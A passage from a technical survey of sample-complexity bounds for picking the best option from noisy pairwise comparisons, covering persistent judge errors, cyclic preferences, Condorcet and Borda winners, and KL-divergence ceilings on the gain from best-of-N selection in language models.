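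Because the tolerance shrinks, each match needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons as in the round before, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The number of matches halves each round, so the total number of comparisons stays proportional to n. A lower bound derived from the work of Feige and colleagues has the same order, so only the constant can improve.

For sixteen drafts with ε = δ = 0.05, the published schedule permits up to 574,000 comparisons, which is (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) multiplied by a constant of about thirty. Giving each of the four rounds an equal share of ε and δ would lower the maximum to 244,000. Both totals are worst cases for drafts that are almost tied, and a match ends early when one draft is clearly ahead.

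Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, turn a within-ε method into one that finds the exact best. They work with a threshold that starts at one half and halves each round. In each round, the selector finds an option within a third of the threshold of the best one, compares every remaining option with it, and drops those that seem to trail the best by more than the threshold. An option that trails the best by g tends to survive until the threshold falls to about g. The last round it takes part in uses on the order of 1/g² comparisons on it, and the earlier rounds together use no more than a fixed fraction of that. The total is therefore of order

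Σ (1/gᵢ²) (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/gᵢ))

where the sum runs over the inferior options and gᵢ is the gap between the best option and option i. The selector never has to know the gaps in advance.

The same approach finds the best k options if gᵢ measures each option's distance from the boundary, which is its gap over the (k+1)-th option if it belongs to the top k and its gap below the k-th otherwise. The first logarithm becomes ln(n/δ). Ren and colleagues conjecture that ln(k/δ) would be enough, as it is when the selector only needs to be within ε.

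Their matching lower bound assumes Thurstone's model, with all values between 0 and 1 and δ below 0.01. No such bound can hold for every set of win probabilities, as Ren and colleagues illustrated in 2019 with three options. Suppose the judge prefers the best to the second 51% of the time, the second to the third 98% of the time, and the best to the third 99% of the time. A selector could look for the most lopsided pair and declare its winner the best. Telling 99% from 98% is much easier than telling 51% from 50%, because each comparison provides about twenty times as much evidence. In general, if the best beats the second with probability 1/2 + g, this trick takes on the order of 1/g comparisons, up to a logarithm, instead of the 1/g² expected under the inverse-square law. The example satisfies both strong transitivity and the triangle inequality. But the trick fails on other inputs, because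 the most lopsided pair doesn't always contain the best option. The lower bounds apply only to methods with a guarantee for every input they might face.

Real preferences often violate both assumptions. Ren and colleagues tested their methods on win probabilities taken from an Irish election with 12 candidates and a web-search dataset with 28 pages. Neither dataset satisfied strong transitivity or the triangle inequality, yet every run returned the correct options, as ranked by average winning probability. This is encouraging for cases where the two assumptions fail, but the experiment drew answers independently from fixed vote shares, so it could not test the independence assumption.

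### Learning the optimal shares

Elimination achieves the optimal order of growth but not the optimal constant. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a procedure that achieves both. As δ goes to zero, its average number of comparisons divided by ln(1/δ) tends to 1/Γ*, and no method with the same guarantee can do better. They assume that each option has a fixed value within known limits, that the k-th and (k+1)-th values differ, and that a known formula, such as Bradley-Terry, links differences in value to the judge's answers. The procedure also accepts numerical answers about how much better one option is.

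An alternative world with a different top k must reverse at least one pair made up of a top-k option and one outside the top k. There are k(n − k) of these boundary pairs, or n − 1 when the goal is to find the single best option. The problem is manageable because, for each pair, the procedure needs to consider only the world that is hardest to detect among those that reverse it.

After every answer, the selector

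- refits all the values to the answers so far by maximum likelihood;
- checks, for each boundary pair in the current estimate, how much worse the data fit if that pair is reversed, and stops if even the smallest difference exceeds a threshold;
- otherwise picks a boundary pair at random, finds the least detectable world that reverses it, and raises the shares of the comparisons that would expose that world.

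It then compares the pair that is furthest behind its target share. It also spreads a small, shrinking fraction of the comparisons equally across all pairs, so misleading early results cannot make it permanently overlook a good option.

Goldberger and Rudi ran simulations at δ = 0.01, averaging over 100 runs. They compared their procedure with two versions of Ren and colleagues' elimination method and with Heckel and colleagues' Active Ranking. When they drew the values at random from a range of width 10β, their procedure used the fewest comparisons throughout. When the values were equally spaced, 0.1β apart, it used about as many comparisons as a version that knew the optimal shares from the start, but elimination came to need fewer than either as the number of options grew.

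The stopping threshold caused the problem because it includes a term proportional to the sum of the squared estimated values. For 100 equally spaced options, the true sum is about 833 in units of β², while ln(1/δ) is only 4.6 at δ = 0.01. The selector therefore keeps comparing long after it has found the right answer. The advantage returns when δ is small enough for ln(1/δ) to dominate, but few applications need a failure probability that low. All the methods returned the correct set in every instance, which also suggests that their stopping rules are conservative at this δ. The procedure remained competitive in a third set of simulations, which used win probabilities that no set of values could produce.

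### What a formula for the judge is worth

Heckel and colleagues prove that knowing the Bradley-Terry formula reduces the number of comparisons a selector needs by at most a logarithmic factor, even though the model has very few parameters. The result holds as long as all win probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1.

Active Ranking uses no formula for the win probabilities. It scores each option by its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent, which it estimates from the option's wins against random opponents. The selector stops testing an option once its score is clearly above or below the boundary. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is the sum of the inverse squared gaps in score. For selectors that are given the formula, Heckel and colleagues prove a lower bound equal to the same sum multiplied by ln(1/(2δ)) and a constant.

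That constant depends heavily on how evenly matched the options are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it is 0.164 if every win probability lies between 37.5% and 62.5%, and 0.07 if the range is 25% to 75%. In the running example with β = σ, the best draft beats the worst about 97% of the time, and the constant drops to 0.00017. The theorem is then too weak to rule out large savings. Goldberger and Rudi's random values spread even further, and their model-based procedure beat Active Ranking there.

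The theorem also measures gaps in average score, which can be much smaller than the gaps in direct matches. With a constant-error judge at e = 0.3, the best of sixteen drafts beats the runner-up 70% of the time, but their average scores differ by only 0.027 because both beat all the other drafts equally often. Ren and colleagues note that score-based methods then need on the order of n² comparisons, whereas a knockout tournament needs on the order of n. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers a family of smooth formulas that excludes the constant-error model. So knowing that even neighbours in the ranking are easy to tell apart can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. The exact shape of the judge's error curve is much less useful to know when the options are evenly matched.

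Counting wins also works when the selector draws all its pairs at random in advance. According to Heckel and colleagues, Shah and Wainwright showed that ranking options by their number of wins finds the top k with high probability after on the order of n ln n/g² comparisons, where g is now the difference in score between the k-th and (k+1)-th options. They also proved that no method using such randomly drawn pairs can improve on that order. Ren and colleagues report that Chen and Suh achieved the same order under the Bradley-Terry model with a fixed set of pairs, where g is the gap in winning probability between the k-th and (k+1)-th options, so assuming the Bradley-Terry formula does not change the rate here either.

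A fixed plan must compare every option as often as the hardest distinction requires, because the selector cannot know in advance which options will be close to the boundary. In the sixteen-draft example, comparing every rival with the best draft as often as the runner-up requires would raise the total from 262 to about 1,410. The difference grows with n. If neighbouring scores are about 1/n apart, an adaptive selector needs on the order of n² comparisons and a fixed plan n³, ignoring logarithmic factors. Heckel and colleagues expect adaptive selection to need far fewer comparisons in practice too. They base this on the published scores of proposals in two online surveys, one about New York City's environment and one about education, but did not rerun the surveys adaptively.

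### Naming the best and getting a good one

Adding options usually brings the top two closer together. In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations with random values from a fixed range, every method needed more comparisons as the number of options, n, grew, partly for this reason. When values are spread evenly over a range, the average gap between the top two shrinks like 1/n, so with ten times as many options, telling the top two apart takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

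For normally distributed values, the gap shrinks far more slowly, roughly like σ/√(2 ln n). The table gives the average gap for three values of n. The third column gives the minimum number of comparisons needed to distinguish two options with that gap, assuming β = σ, δ = 0.05 and a selector that does not know the gap. The last column gives the share of the possible gain that a selector loses by taking the runner-up, calculated as the gap divided by the best option's average lead over a random draw.

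| Options | Average gap between the top two | Comparisons to separate them | Share of the gain lost with the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48σ | 94 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.29σ | 258 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20σ | about 540 | 4% |

As n grows, naming the best option gets harder while choosing the second best costs less and less.

The averages in the table don't show the cases that need the most comparisons. In about 9% of random sets of sixteen drafts, the top two are less than 0.05σ apart. Separating them then takes at least 8,500 comparisons, and picking the wrong one loses less than 3% of the average gain. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons and halves the loss from picking the wrong one. Even smaller gaps are common enough that a selector that must name the best draft with 95% reliability on every set needs an infinite number of comparisons on average.

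## What if repeated questions repeat the same error, or preferences form cycles?

The bounds so far assume that a repeated question gets an independent answer, but many judges don't give one. People often stick to an answer they remember, and a deterministic program always repeats its answer. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (Addanki, Galhotra and Saha, 2021) cites earlier work in which asking again often left the error unchanged and sometimes made errors more common.

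In the persistent-error model, repeating a question about a pair of options always returns the same answer. Each pair's answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the answers about other pairs. The sixteen drafts form 120 pairs, so the selector can get at most 120 independent answers, however many questions it asks.

### What one answer per pair can support

Even with all 120 answers, the selector often cannot tell which draft is best. At e = 0.3, the best draft loses its only comparison with the runner-up 30% of the time. As in the lower bound for fixed plans, no other comparison helps tell the two apart.

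A swapping argument gives an exact limit. Suppose the selector returns draft A, whose true rank is j. Now exchange A with the draft just below it in the true order, and leave all the answers as they were. Only the comparison between these two drafts has different odds in the new world, so the same answers are at least e/(1−e) times as probable there as in the old one. The selector sees the same answers and returns A again, but A now has rank j + 1. If all orderings are equally likely, then

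P(returned option has rank j + 1) ≥ (e/(1−e)) × P(returned option has rank j)

At e = 0.3 the factor is 3/7. The probabilities of returning the best draft, the second best, the third and so on can therefore shrink by no more than this factor at each step, and they have to add up to one. This caps the probability of returning the best draft at 57%. The returned draft lies outside the top three at least 7.9% of the time, so a selector with δ = 0.05 cannot even promise one of the top three. In a large field, a promise to return one of the top k with failure probability δ requires

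k ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln((1−e)/e)

whatever the number of comparisons.

Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2017), in *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors*, used a similar swap to study complete rankings. Exchanging two options that are d places apart changes the odds of 2d − 1 comparisons: the one between them and two for each option in between. Any method therefore puts them in the wrong order with probability at least ½(e/(1−e))^(2d−1). For d of order log n, this probability is still above 1/n, so no method can keep every option closer than order log n places to its true rank with probability 1 − 1/n. The sum of all the displacements must also be of order n on average, because any method reverses a fixed fraction of neighbouring pairs.

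Ten years earlier, *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) had shown that a selector can achieve both orders of growth. The selector takes the answers about all the pairs and finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, which is also the most likely ranking when e is constant. With high probability, any such ranking puts every option within order log n places of its true rank, and the displacements add up to order n.

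Their proof considers a ranking that disagrees with the true one on D pairs. This ranking can fit the answers as well as the true one only if at least half of the answers on those pairs are wrong, which has probability at most exp(−2D(1/2 − e)²). At e = 0.3 and D = 100, this bound is about 0.0003. The number of rankings with a total displacement of up to cn grows only exponentially in n, so for a large enough constant c, the chance that any distant ranking fits as well as the true one is small. Similarly, an option can move m places only if about half of its comparisons with the options it passes are wrong, which becomes very unlikely once m is well above log n.

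Computing the best-fitting ranking is a separate difficulty. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, derive the running time that the 2007 analysis guarantees, which at e = 0.3 is n raised to a power of about four million. Their method achieves the same two orders of displacement in time proportional to n log n for constant e below 1/4. It is still unknown whether a method this fast exists for every e below one half, and the running example is in the unresolved range.

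Braverman and Mossel also showed that a selector that chooses its pairs adaptively needs only on the order of n log n of the answers. Randomly chosen pairs are much less useful. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) shows that M random pairs are enough to keep the largest displacement to order n²/M, apart from logarithmic factors. Under this bound, getting close to log n takes nearly all the pairs.

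### Choosing one option under persistent errors

Addanki and colleagues show that comparing every pair and returning the option with the most wins guarantees only a rank of order √(n log(1/δ)). With 1,000 options and e = 0.3, an option's number of wins has a standard deviation of about 14.5, while moving down one place in the ranking lowers the expected number by only 0.4. An option 51 places below the best therefore finishes with more wins than the best about 16% of the time.

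Much of this variation comes from comparisons with distant opponents, which add noise to the win totals without separating options of similar rank. Geissmann and colleagues' 2017 method avoids this by comparing each option only with its neighbours in the current order. It then sorts the options again by their wins, halves the neighbourhood size and repeats.

In simulations of the method on 100 random instances per setting, with 1,024 options and e = 1/4, options ended up 4.9 places from their true rank on average, and the largest displacement was 54. With 16,384 options, these figures rose only to 5.1 and 71. At e = 1/3, the average rose from 14 to 20 over the same increase in options, so the total displacement may grow faster than n when the judge is that noisy. These results are much better than the theory for this method, which covers only e below 1/16. The lower bound is also weak, since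 at e = 1/4 it shows only that the average displacement is at least 0.08 places.

To select a single option, Addanki and colleagues use a simple filter. They draw a small random sample, count how many sample members each other option beats, discard the options with low counts, and repeat. The filter uses on the order of n log²(n/δ) comparisons and returns an option whose rank is of order log²(n/δ). They also cite a more complicated method that reaches rank log n with n log n comparisons and failure probability 1/n.

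Persistent errors add little time if a rank of order log n is good enough. *A Nearly Optimal Algorithm for Approximate Minimum Selection with Unreliable Comparisons* (Leucci and Liu, 2018) gives an algorithm for the same relaxed goal with independent errors. It returns one of the best k options with probability 1 − 1/n in an expected time of order (n/k) log n, apart from a small extra term. For k of order log n this is proportional to n, so persistent errors increase the time by at most a factor of log n. However, the selector can go on to find the exact best option only if the errors are independent.

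### When the judge has a systematic bias

Errors on different pairs are still independent in the persistent-error model, so the answers about many pairs can together correct a mistake about one. Braverman and Mossel note that full independence is not necessary, as long as each answer is right with a probability at least a fixed amount above one half, even given the other answers.

A systematic bias can violate this weaker condition as well. Suppose draft A is long, draft B is short, and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. In one world, A is better by 0.5β and the judge ignores length. In the other, B is better by 0.5β, but the judge gives long drafts a bonus of β. In both worlds A appears to lead by 0.5β, so the judge picks A 62% of the time. If the values of the other drafts differ between the worlds in the same way, with every long draft worth β less in the second, then no comparison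 has different odds in the two worlds. It follows that

KL = Σ E[N(A,B)] d(A,B) = Σ E[N(A,B)] × 0 = 0 for every M

TV = 0, so δ ≥ (1 − TV)/2 = 1/2

Suppose judges favor longer drafts, and this bias makes their answers equally likely whether A or B is the best draft. Any selector then fails at least half the time in one of the two cases, however many comparisons it makes. Adding judges who share the bias does not help. Comparing only drafts of equal length removes the length bonus, but then the selector cannot tell whether the best long draft is better than the best short one. To decide that, it needs other information, such as the size of the bonus or answers from a judge known to ignore length.

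### Cycles in the answers and cycles in the preferences

Even when a true ranking exists, errors produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With one answer per pair and e = 0.3, any three drafts form a cycle with probability 21%. Sixteen drafts contain 560 such triples, so they produce about 118 cycles on average, compared with 140 if the judge tossed a coin for every answer. If errors are persistent, a selector cannot check whether a particular cycle is a mistake by asking again. Geissmann and colleagues cite a result by Kunisky and colleagues that a selector can still detect whether there is a ranking behind the answers as a whole, for large n, when the judge's edge over chance is well above n^(−3/4), which is about half a percentage point for 1,000 options.

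Preferences can also form a cycle when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three judges rank drafts A, B, and C, each by a different criterion. The accuracy judge ranks them A, B, C, the clarity judge B, C, A, and the brevity judge C, A, B. If the selector puts each question to a judge picked at random, A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and C beats A two-thirds of the time. No set of true values R fits these figures, because if A is worth more than B and B more than C, then A is worth more than C. More comparisons would measure these rates more precisely, but they wouldn't remove the cycle.

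The selector then needs another definition of the best option. The table applies four definitions to two sets of win probabilities. In the cyclic case, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 65% of the time and C beats A 80% of the time. In the ordered case, D beats each of E and F 55% of the time, and E beats F 90% of the time.

| Winner | Definition | Cyclic case | Ordered case |
|---|---|---|---|
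| Condorcet | Beats every other option more than half the time | None | D |
| Borda | Has the highest average chance of beating a random opponent | C (57.5%) | E (67.5%) |
| Copeland | Beats the largest number of options more than half the time | Three-way tie | D |
| von Neumann | A random mixture of options that no option beats more than half the time | A 27%, B 55%, C 18% | D |

The ordered case has no cycle, but its Condorcet and Borda winners differ. D is the Condorcet winner because it narrowly beats both other drafts, while E is the Borda winner because it loses narrowly to D and beats F easily. The winners can differ because the case violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require D to beat F at least 90% of the time. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the only Copeland winner and the only von Neumann winner.

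A von Neumann winner always exists because choosing a draft to beat an opponent's is a symmetric zero-sum game. Every such game with finitely many choices has a mixed strategy that wins at least half the time on average. The drawback is that the selector may have to return a draft at random. In the cyclic case, the mixture gives the least weight to C, the Borda winner. C's average is high because it beats A 80% of the time, but it usually loses to B.

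Copeland's rule ignores margins, which wastes information if there is a true ranking and the judge is noisy. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) reports that the Borda count outperformed several other rules, including Copeland's, in simulations of this situation.

The Borda winner depends on the choice of opponents. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines the normalised Borda score as an average over the distribution of opponents, with half a win for an option that meets itself. In the ordered case, if F makes up only 10% of the opponents and D and E make up 45% each, D scores 52.8% and E scores 51.8%. D becomes the Borda winner although no preference has changed. Someone could therefore change the result by adding or removing weak drafts.

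Uneven sampling has a similar effect. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) describes simulations in which options mostly met opponents of similar strength. Borda scores performed poorly in all three scenarios because they mainly reflected how well each option did against those similar opponents.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model does not settle which definition to use. Its ranking agrees with the Borda ranking if the model is correct and every pair counts equally, but the two can disagree even when the model is only slightly wrong. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) gives an example in which the win probabilities approach a Bradley-Terry model as n grows, but a standard Bradley-Terry ranking still reverses the Borda order of two options whose Borda counts differ by a fixed amount.

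### The cost of finding a Borda winner

The tournament by Falahatgar and colleagues relied on strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. A second paper from 2017 by Falahatgar and others, *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*, showed that finding an option within ε of the highest Borda score takes a number of comparisons linear in n, even with no assumptions about the win probabilities. Ranking the options by Borda score takes on the order of n log n comparisons. The paper also showed that strong stochastic transitivity alone is enough to find a near-best option in the ordinary sense with linearly many comparisons, but that a full ranking then takes on the order of n².

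Active Ranking estimates each option's Borda score from its wins against random opponents. Cycles don't prevent ranking by this score because each option has a single number, like a coin with a fixed probability of heads. Finding an option whose score is within ε of the best is an ordinary bandit problem, which elimination methods solve with on the order of (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) comparisons.

Unlike in direct matches, the tolerance is useful here even when the judge has the same error rate on every pair. For the sixteen drafts with e = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, the best draft and the runner-up are both acceptable choices, but the third-best is not.

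### The cost of finding a Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner must beat every opponent, so a single opponent that usually beats an option rules that option out. The selector may not know which opponent that is.

In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen separate the cost of finding such an opponent from the cost of confirming the result. They call these exploration and certification. The lower bound for certification comes from Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021). Let gᵢ be the amount by which the strongest opponent of option i exceeds a 50% chance of beating it. For win probabilities between 25% and 75% and δ below 1/6, the average number of comparisons satisfies

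M ≥ ¼ Σ ln(1/(4δ)) / gᵢ²

where the sum runs over every option except the Condorcet winner. The proof follows the one for a constant-error judge. The informative comparisons for option i are now those with opponents that beat it, and each provides at most about 4gᵢ² nats.

Suppose there are 100 options, and the Condorcet winner beats each of the others only 51% of the time. The other 99 form a ring, in an order the selector doesn't know, where each option loses to the one before it 75% of the time. Remaining match-ups are nearly even. The selector could confirm the winner directly by showing that it beats each of the others. At δ = 0.05, this takes on the order of 99 × ln(20)/0.01², or about three million comparisons.

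The selector could instead rule out the 99 others. If someone gave it a list of each option's strongest opponent, it would only have to check the list. This step, called certification, takes on the order of 99 × ln(20)/0.25², or about 4,700 comparisons. Without the list, the selector has to try up to 99 opponents for each option and compare each pair about 1/0.25² = 16 times to detect a 75% match-up. This step, called exploration, takes on the order of 160,000 comparisons, far more than certification but far fewer than the direct approach.

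Exploration gets cheaper if an option has several strong opponents, because the selector needs to find only one of them. Let sᵢ be the number of opponents the selector would accept for option i, counted from the strongest down, and let gᵢ now be the margin of the weakest of these. The two costs are then

certification: Σ ln(1/δ) / gᵢ²

exploration: Σ n/(sᵢgᵢ²) + max over i of n ln(1/δ)/(sᵢgᵢ²)

If every option in the ring lost 75% of its comparisons with each of ten others, exploration would fall to about 16,000 and certification would stay the same. Accepting opponents that win by smaller margins makes a suitable opponent easier to find, because there are more of them, but harder to confirm.

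With probability at least 1 − δ, the method that Saad and colleagues propose uses no more comparisons, up to constants and logarithmic factors, than the direct approach or exploration plus certification with the best choice of sᵢ, whichever needs fewer. The method does not need to know the best sᵢ in advance. One of the logarithmic factors is raised to the sixth power, so the figures for the ring show the relative numbers of comparisons but do not predict actual totals.

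The paper's lower bound shows that a selector cannot avoid exploration in general. For any method that meets its target δ, and any set of win probabilities without ties, there is another set with the same Condorcet winner, the same best choice of sᵢ and the same margins gᵢ on which, with probability at least δ, the method needs at least the sum of the two comparison counts, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof builds this second set by placing the strong opponents among those the method is slow to test. The bound therefore applies to the worst arrangement, and a selector with good guesses about which options beat which could do better.

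Exploration needs a number of comparisons that mostly does not depend on δ, since the selector can find a promising opponent with moderate confidence and check it afterwards. In the original ring, certification takes as many comparisons as this part of exploration only when ln(1/δ) is about 100, a failure probability of around 10⁻⁴³. Results that let δ go to zero with n fixed are therefore of little use for a selector with many options and an ordinary target failure probability. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the selector does not need to search for a different strongest opponent for each option, because the best option is the strongest opponent of all the others. The lower bound for certification then matches the number of comparisons the direct approach needs, up to constants and logarithms.

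Saad and colleagues tested the method on artificial win probabilities in which 30% of the match-ups between inferior options were lopsided and the rest were even. With 64 options, it used fewer comparisons than a method using the direct approach. An older method that looks for strong opponents and then verifies them was sometimes competitive, but its total grew much faster as the number of options rose to 900. The test somewhat favours their method, because they built the win probabilities to contain the kind of information it uses. They also scaled each method's numerical constant to offset conservative theory, so the growth rates are more informative than the totals.

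## How much value can a selector gain by departing from its default choice?

A selector that cannot name the best option may still return a much better one than a random draw would. To do so, it has to favour some options over others, and the KL divergence K of its choice from the base policy limits the gain. If the values under the base policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

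gain ≤ σ√(2K)

A divergence of 0.5 nats therefore allows a gain of at most σ, 2 nats allow 2σ, and 4.5 nats allow 3σ.

### Deriving the ceiling

Let Q be the distribution of outcomes under the base policy and P the distribution under the selector. For a language model answering one prompt, an outcome is a response. Each response has a fixed value, so R varies only because the response does. For the sixteen drafts, the values are also random, so an outcome consists of all the values, everything the selector sees and the draft it returns. P and Q then differ only in how the draft is chosen. By the chain rule for KL divergence, KL(P‖Q) equals the divergence of the selector's choice from the base policy, averaged over what the selector might see. KL(P‖Q) therefore equals K in both settings.

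The proof by Aouad and colleagues starts from the entropy inequality, also called the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. For any function f of the outcome (as long as the averages exist),

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[exp(f)]

To see why, multiply the probability of each outcome under Q by exp(f) and rescale the results so that they add up to one. Call the new distribution Q_f. The definition of KL divergence then gives

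KL(P‖Q_f) = KL(P‖Q) − E_P[f] + ln E_Q[exp(f)]

The left side cannot be negative, and rearranging the right side gives the inequality.

Now let f = t(R − μ), where μ is the average value under the base policy and t is any positive number. The average of f under P is t times the gain. For normally distributed values, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) under Q is exp(t²σ²/2). This holds for the sixteen drafts because the base policy ignores the values, so the draft it returns has the same value distribution as any other. Substituting both averages gives

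t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The second line holds for every t, so we can choose the t that minimizes the right side. The first term falls as t grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, at t = √(2K)/σ. Each term is then σ√(K/2), so their sum is σ√(2K).

The proof also works when the values are not exactly normal, as long as their distribution is sub-Gaussian, meaning that the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. In that case, σ may be larger than the standard deviation.

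When a selector's information fully determines its choice among sixteen drafts, K is 2.77 nats and the gain is at most 2.35σ. Returning the best draft every time gains 1.77σ.

The proof does not depend on how the selector makes its choice, so the ceiling applies even to a selector that sees the true values, and a low divergence limits its gain too. For the same reason, the ceiling does not indicate how good a proxy is. A selector that always returns the longest draft also has K = 2.77, but its gain is zero if length is unrelated to value.

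### The policy that reaches the ceiling

The entropy inequality becomes an equality when P is the reweighted distribution Q_f. The selector that gains the most value for its divergence therefore uses exponential tilting, which multiplies each response's base probability by exp(R/λ), where λ > 0, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller λ favours valuable responses more strongly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that tilting by the true value gives the best possible trade-off between value and divergence.

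If the values are normally distributed, tilting shifts their distribution up by σ²/λ without changing its spread. The divergence K is σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is exactly σ√(2K). The square root appears because the gain is proportional to the size of the shift, while the divergence is proportional to its square. The gain per nat is therefore largest near the base policy. The first 0.02 nats can add 0.2σ, but going from 2 to 2.02 nats adds only 0.01σ.

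Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the gain from tilting, whatever the distribution of values:

gain = λ (KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P))

The proof uses the fact that, for the tilted policy, ln(P/Q) equals R/λ minus a constant. Its average is KL(P‖Q) under P and −KL(Q‖P) under Q. Subtracting the second average from the first removes the constant, so the two divergences add up to the gain divided by λ. The paper presents the formula as disproving the idea that the best possible gain grows like √K. The gain does not grow this way in general, but it does for normal values, because the two divergences are then equal and the formula reduces to σ√(2K).

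A language model cannot easily sample from the tilted policy because choosing even one token would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text (as Khalaf and colleagues point out). Best-of-N is a practical substitute. Khalaf and colleagues also propose a variant in which the number of candidates is one plus a Poisson random number. When scores are uniformly distributed under the base policy, this variant needs at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the tilted policy with the same average score.

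### Divergence and mutual information

Aouad and colleagues trace the √K dependence to work by Russo and Zou (2015), who studied analysts who examine many estimates and then choose which one to report in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* In one example, an analyst calculates the correlation between weight change and the activity of each of 2,000 genes, then reports the highest one. The reported correlation tends to be too high because an estimate is more likely to be selected if noise has raised it.

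Russo and Zou proved that the average overstatement is at most σ√(2I). Here σ measures the noise in each estimate, and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of estimate and the values of all the estimates. For the sixteen drafts, the random value of a draft takes the place of a noisy estimate, and the overstatement becomes the gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 I(J;R))

J is the number of the draft that the selector returns, and R stands for all sixteen values.

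This ceiling is never higher than σ√(2K). Let S be everything the selector sees, and let the average choice be the distribution of J averaged over S. For a fixed base policy,

K = I(J;S) + KL(average choice‖base policy)

This equation follows from factoring the ratio of the selector's probability to the base probability into the ratio of the selector's probability to its average and the ratio of that average to the base probability. Taking logarithms and averaging gives the two terms. The second cannot be negative, so K is at least I(J;S). The selector's choice depends on the values only through S, so it cannot carry more information about the values than about S. Therefore I(J;R) ≤ I(J;S) ≤ K.

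A selector that always returns draft 3 has K = 2.77, all of it from the second term. For the selector that returns the longest draft, I(J;S) is 2.77 if each draft is equally likely to be the longest, but I(J;R) is zero. For a selector that always returns the best draft, K, I(J;S) and I(J;R) are all 2.77.

With a noisy judge, the ceiling computed from K can be far above the gain that is possible. Suppose a selector has two drafts and returns whichever one the judge with e = 0.3 prefers in a single comparison. K is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which gives a ceiling of 1.18σ. The mutual information between the choice and the values equals the judge's capacity, only 0.082 nats, and using it instead of K lowers the ceiling to 0.41σ. The actual gain is 0.23σ.

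Russo and Zou also considered a selector that can identify a top group but cannot rank the options within it. If it picks at random from the top four of sixteen drafts, the mutual information is ln 16 − ln 4 = 1.39 nats. The ceiling on the gain is 1.67σ, and the actual gain is 1.20σ. The gain is a larger fraction of the ceiling when both the field and the top group are large.

### The divergence of best-of-N

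The divergence of best-of-N depends only on N if no two responses have the same score. Replace each score by its quantile u, the share of base-policy responses that score lower. Under the base policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of N quantiles is below u only if all N are, which has probability u^N, so its density is N u^(N−1). The KL divergence from the uniform distribution is then

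∫ N u^(N−1) ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N + (N−1) E[ln u] = ln N − (N−1)/N

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and the last step uses E[ln u] = −1/N for the highest of N quantiles.

For N = 16 this is 1.84 nats, compared with 2.77 for the same choice among sixteen numbered drafts. The larger figure includes information about the fifteen rejected drafts, since they must all be worse than the one returned. That information adds nothing to the value of the returned draft, so it can be left out, which lowers the ceiling from 2.35σ to 1.92σ.

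Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the σ√(2K) ceiling for language-model policies in general and combined it with this formula. Earlier experiments had found that scores rose roughly like √K, both for best-of-N and for models trained by reinforcement learning. Mroueh's explanation is that the distribution of scores under the base policy sets the ceiling, so a better optimisation algorithm cannot raise it, but a base policy with more varied responses can. Doubling the ceiling requires either doubling σ or quadrupling the divergence.

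The table compares the ceiling with the exact expected gain of best-of-N for normal values, assuming that the score is the true value.

| N | Divergence, nats | Ceiling | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.44σ | 3.25σ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 5.06σ | 4.86σ |

Best-of-N achieves over 90% of the ceiling in every row. It falls slightly short because it reduces the spread of values as well as raising their average. With N = 16, the returned drafts have a standard deviation of 0.54σ, whereas tilting would keep it at σ. The tilted policy could reach the same gain of 1.77σ with 1.56 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16.

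Further gains soon require far more drafts. Doubling the gain of best-of-16 takes about 2,800. The win rate, the probability that the returned response beats a single fresh draw, levels off much sooner. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it cannot exceed N/(N+1). That limit is already 94% at N = 16, although increasing N to 1,024 would add another 1.5σ of value.

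Beirami and colleagues also showed that the divergence formula is in general only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, best-of-N returns the worse one only when every draw is the worse one. The true divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 at N = 16 and keeps growing with N.

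The formula is exact when scores are continuous and the score determines the response. Mroueh shows that it remains an upper bound when several responses can share a score, as long as best-of-N does not favour any of the tied responses. Real models have a finite number of possible responses, so some error always remains. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1)q if no response has a probability above q. If q is one in a million and N = 16, the error is less than 0.0005 nats.

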